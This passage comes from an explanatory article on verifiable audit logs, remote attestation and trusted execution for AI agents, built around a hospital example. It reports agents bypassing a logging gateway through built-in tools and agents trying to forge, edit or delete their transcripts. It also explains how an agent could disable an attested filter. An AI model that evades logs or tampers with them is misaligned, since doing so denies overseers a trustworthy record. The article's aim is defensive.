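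Instead of using a blockchain, the hospital could send each root to a regulator or a timestamping service, which would probably be simpler. *Agent Flight Recorder*'s argument for a blockchain applies mainly to parties who haven't agreed in advance on anyone to trust.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. It checks each tool call and adds its decision to a hash chain, including refusals. This took at most 0.03 milliseconds per call. The operator has to arrange an outside anchor separately. Without one, someone with full control of the gateway could rewrite the whole log unnoticed.

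The gateway also has a weakness that an anchor can't fix. Each user message carries a code computed with a secret key, and the gateway holds a copy of that key. If the log shows that Ada told the agent to email Chen, the hospital could have forged her message. The hospital can rely on the log as proof that Ada sent it, but a court that distrusts the hospital shouldn't. With a public-key signature, only Ada would hold the signing key, and anyone could check the signature. Kodathala recommends this for disputes with the operator, though it requires managing more keys and the check is slower.

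### Deleting text without breaking the chain

Bob may ask the hospital to delete his data, which seems to conflict with keeping an unalterable log. Both systems solve this by putting only a hash of the sensitive text in the chain and storing the text itself separately, encrypted. When aiAuthZ deletes the encrypted text, it keeps the original log entry and adds a new one to record the deletion. The chain still passes verification because its hashes never covered the encrypted text.

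*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each event with its own key, derived from a key for the whole batch. The hospital can give an auditor the keys for the three events that concern Bob without revealing the other 97, but an auditor who obtains the batch key can read all 100. To erase an event permanently, the hospital must destroy the event's key and also destroy or replace the batch key, because it could otherwise derive the event's key again.

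The hash that remains can still reveal short or predictable text. If an entry said only "Bob has diabetes", anyone who guessed that sentence could hash it and check whether the two hashes match. The hospital can prevent this by adding a random value to the text before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the text. The time of the event and the name of the tool may also remain readable.

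### Events that never reached the log

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and completeness if it includes every event it should. Hashes protect only integrity. If the agent emailed Chen by a route that the logger doesn't cover, every hash would match and Bob would find no sign of the email. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Kodathala encountered this problem when testing two agent programs. Both had access to the gateway, but their built-in tools for files, commands and the web were still on. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. An operator can prevent this by making the gateway the agent's only connection to the network and keeping all passwords in the gateway.

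PunkGo's guarantee of completeness is narrower than it sounds. When Zhang submitted 20 actions in one test, PunkGo recorded the 15 it permitted but, unlike the original CamFlow, left no entry for the five it refused. PunkGo also records what an agent reports about a command without checking whether it is true, so the Merkle tree preserves false reports too.

Brömme (2026) points out in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that a logger under someone else's control could likewise replace a message with a harmless one before hashing it. Agents may also try to interfere with the evidence. Brömme cites the investigation into the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators documented attempts by agents to forge, edit or delete parts of their transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of forged tool calls. The logger therefore has to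 be one that neither the agent nor the operator can control or tamper with.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) tests whether an agent's log is complete by comparing it with a record that the agent doesn't write. Suppose the hospital claims that in March its agent sent Chen nothing from Bob's record. An auditor could compare the agent's log with the mail server's. An email that appears only in the server's log would reveal a gap in the agent's.

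Zhao also requires the hospital to specify the exact rule, the period, the records and who writes them before anyone looks at the evidence. The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** one verified email broke the rule, even if other records are missing.
- **Supported:** the records cover every email, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** a record needed for the decision is missing.

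In Zhao's worked example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm it, but the separate permission server has no record of an approval. That single email contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete for that period. For another email, the auditor can't reach a verdict because the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving it to new storage.

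Bob's hospital probably controls its own mail server, so it could alter both logs. A receipt signed by Chen's mail provider, as Figuera proposed, would be better evidence. But comparing records cannot reveal an action that appears in none of them.

### Remote attestation step by step

Bob would have more reason to believe the log was complete if he knew that a particular program had handled every email and logged each one. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide evidence of this. It is a protected area of a computer whose memory the operating system and the machine's owner are not supposed to be able to read or change. Suppose the hospital publishes the code of a gateway that checks labels and writes the log, and then runs it in a TEE. Bob's computer can check this by remote attestation:

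1. **Measurement:** when the gateway starts, the hardware computes a hash of its code.
2. **Nonce:** Bob's computer sends a new random number, called a nonce, so that the hospital can't reuse an old reply.
3. **Signature:** the hardware signs the measurement and the nonce with a secret key that the hospital can't read.
4. **Comparison:** Bob's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, confirms the nonce, and compares the measurement with the hash it expects for the published code.

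The signed statement is

Sign(H(code), nonce)

The signed statement shows that the published gateway was running when Bob asked. To link the statement to a particular answer, the program can add a hash of the request and the response. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this for guardrails, which are filters that check an agent's requests, actions or answers, in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They simulated a developer who secretly changed the guardrail's code, altered the signed statement or replaced the answer. The check detected all 210 attempts.

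Running in the TEE made the filters and the agent's answers 25% to 38% slower. Producing a statement took about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one suitable for the same agent, mainly because the protected area needed much more memory.

Attestation can also cover the recorder in an operating system. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* describes how a security chip can store a running hash of the startup software, the kernel and the programs loaded afterwards. An auditor can compare this hash with known values to confirm that the machine started with an unmodified CamFlow recorder. The method assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

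For agents, *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests attesting the gateway that handles tool calls, but doesn't implement this. Bob could then check that the gateway's code included logging and that the agent had no other way to act, instead of assuming that the hospital had left logging on.

### What attestation leaves open

A valid signature identifies the program but doesn't show that it works well. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters that Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Every missed case could still come with a valid attestation. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also search for ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise such attestations as proof of safety.

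A gateway that enforces labels has a similar limit, because it would run exactly as published even if the hospital had given Bob's record the wrong label. Besides its code, the hospital would have to commit to its labels and policy, and someone would have to check that both were right.

The measurement also does not cover software loaded after it. In Jin and colleagues' design, the hardware measures the filter first, and the developer then loads a private agent. If the agent can run commands inside the protected area, it may be able to disable the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text, such as prompts. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that an attested agent can also acquire new tools without anyone noticing. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting both which code an agent runs and whether its observed actions fit the job it was authorised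 to do.

The hospital could also run a second agent without attestation and give it the same record. The first agent's log would be complete but would not cover the second agent. One safeguard is to encrypt the record so that only the attested gateway can unlock it, but Ada could still copy what she reads on her screen.

### Relying on the manufacturer

Bob's check depends on the company whose key signs the statement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the strength of the evidence depends on the hardware's design, an up-to-date list of approved software, and trust in the vendor's attestation service. If the manufacturer lost control of its keys or cooperated with the hospital, a false statement could look genuine.

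Jin and colleagues used Amazon's cloud, where Amazon provides both the machine and the signature. This gives useful evidence to someone who distrusts the agent's developer, but very little to someone who distrusts Amazon.

Data can also leak from a TEE through side channels, such as timing, power use or electromagnetic signals. For example, an attacker might work out a secret key from how long the hardware takes to use it. Shumailov and colleagues describe these leaks as hard to prevent, even when the software has no faults. Large models usually run on GPUs, and the same researchers reported in January 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs had no mechanism to keep data in their memory confidential, unlike CPUs with protected memory.

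### Letting a model do the audit

Someone has to read even a complete, unaltered log, and an auditor who sees every patient's data becomes another party who could misuse it. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*.

Shumailov and colleagues propose having a language model process the private data in a trusted capable model environment. The participants agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The environment enforces these choices, controls all other flows of data, and retains nothing afterwards. In their simplest example, two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. Each enters their wealth as a whole number, and the model may answer only "first" or "second".

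In another of their examples, which is closer to Bob's case, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores personal data insecurely, but the company doesn't want to reveal its code. The model reads the code and the database but may answer only yes or no. Bob's hospital and its regulator could similarly ask such a model whether any email to Chen contained information from Bob's record.

Ordinary software would reject any other output. Each reply could still reveal one bit, as with yes/no answers in FIDES, so the hospital and the regulator would also need to limit the number of questions.

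Cryptographic methods can compute an answer from private data without requiring trust in a model or special hardware, but they are very slow for language models. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite one system that takes about five minutes per token with a seven-billion-parameter model. Shumailov and colleagues accept that their approach gives weaker guarantees, because it relies on the model's abilities instead of a mathematical proof.

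In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now well out of date, was asked to check whether linked points in a diagram always had different colours. It recognised only 14% of the valid solutions, but more often wrote correct code for the same check. An auditor should therefore use ordinary code for exact tasks, such as comparing recipients with a reader list, and use a language model only for questions about meaning.

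Attestation is also more useful with open models and open-source software. If the provider keeps the model secret, an outsider can check that it hasn't changed but can't examine it.

### Duddu and He's implementation

Duddu and He published a working version of such an environment in September 2026. It ran on an Intel TEE with an Nvidia H100 GPU and combined the following components.

| Component | Purpose | Does it depend on what a model has learned? |
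|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | Keeps the server's operator from reading the data | No |
| Attestations | Link the model, inputs, answer and filter results | No |
| Fixed-length generation | Hides the length of the real answer from someone timing it | No |
| Reading every record in a fixed order | Hides which record matched a query | No |
| Adversarial training | Makes the model less likely to reveal protected details | Yes |
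| Monitor | Checks each answer for leaks | Yes |
| Paraphraser | Rewrites answers that the monitor flags | Yes |

Adversarial training disturbs the model's internal values in the direction most likely to cause a leak, and trains the model to withhold the details anyway. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, serves separately as the monitor and the paraphraser. Duddu and He call this pair an information flow control module, but it inspects the finished text, much as FlowSeal's checker does, rather than carrying labels through the computation.

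They tested three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding what several private collections have in common, and searching a private database. The next table gives results for the document task. Leakage is the share of answers to an attacker's queries that revealed protected details, including in paraphrase.

| | Ministral 8B | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage without protection | 100% | 100% | 59% |
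| Leakage after adversarial training | 20% | 12% | 21% |
| Leakage after training and filtering | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Task score before and after | 0.64 to 0.62 | 0.81 to 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.71 |
| Accuracy on general tests before and after | 62.5% to 57.2% | 72.0% to 67.6% | 65.1% to 64.5% |

With all components on, average leakage stayed at or below 5% in every test. The models usually kept most of their ability, though Gemma's score for comparing collections fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Adversarial training sometimes increased leakage. On the database task, it raised Gemma's leakage under indirect questions from 67% to 89%, and the filters then reduced it to 5%.

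These are good results for the attacks tested, but they aren't guarantees. The true leakage may be higher, because the judge that scored the answers was the same model as the monitor and might miss the same paraphrases. An automatic tool chose which names, places and other details counted as protected. If it missed one, the system didn't protect that detail and the test didn't count its disclosure. An attestation can show a regulator that the monitor ran and approved an answer, but not that the approval was correct.

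Most of the delay came from the filters. The main model took about two to three seconds to answer, the monitor added 8.6 seconds, and rewriting a flagged answer added another 29.4. Attestation added less than 0.2% to the computing time, after about a minute to hash the models at startup. The extra time for rewriting may leak information. The fixed length hides how long the main model's answer is, but someone who waits 40 seconds instead of 11 can guess that the monitor found something sensitive.

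Searching the database in a fixed order reduced an observer's chance of identifying the relevant record from 63% to 5%. The computation required grows with every record, and Duddu and He consider the method impractical beyond 100,000 records. They also exclude hardware side-channel attacks on the TEE. Based on Shumailov and colleagues' account of the H100, the operator might still be able to read data in the GPU's memory.

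### What runs inside the TEE

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offer TEEs in their clouds, but a service that uses one may do some of its work outside it. Jin and colleagues ran an agent in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and connected it to Telegram, a messaging service, where users could ask for an attestation. The agent still sent its model queries to an outside provider.

| | Jin and colleagues' agent | Duddu and He's system |
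|---|---|---|
| Where the language model runs | With an outside provider | Inside the TEE |
| Whose keys support the attestation | Amazon's | Intel's and Nvidia's |
| What the attestation covers | The filter and the answer, and optionally the request | The model, prompt, inputs, answer and filter results |
| Who may see the user's data | The developer and the model provider | Nobody outside the TEE, if the hardware is secure |

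Both services can truthfully advertise that they use a TEE. If Ada's hospital chose the design on the left, every query could send Bob's record to the model provider. The attestation would show which provider the program contacted, but not what the provider did with the record.

### Verifying inputs, outputs and control

Bluemke and colleagues define structured transparency as allowing agreed uses of information while preventing others. They divide it into five parts and compare them to sending a letter. The last column applies each part to an audit of Bob's hospital.

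| Part | In a letter | In the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The log stays inside the TEE |
| Output privacy | Leaving out personal details | The regulator receives only yes or no |
| Input verification | The signature | The mail provider's receipts show which emails arrived |
| Output verification | A wax seal | An attestation shows that the agreed check produced the answer |
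| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | The hospital can't change the question, labels or software alone |

A verified output can still be wrong if the input is false. Suppose the hospital removes the email to Chen from the log and then gives the log to the model. The attestation will correctly show that the agreed model produced the answer "no" from this log. The regulator needs anchored roots to detect the deletion, and outside receipts to detect an email that never reached the log.

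Flow governance matters most when the hospital updates its software. If the hospital alone decides which versions are acceptable, it can publish a new gateway that no longer checks emails to Chen. The attestation will still succeed when Bob's computer checks it, because the measurement matches the published code. Bluemke and colleagues suggest sharing control among several parties. For example, the hospital could encrypt Bob's record so that a new version of the gateway can unlock it only after the regulator and a patients' representative have approved that version.
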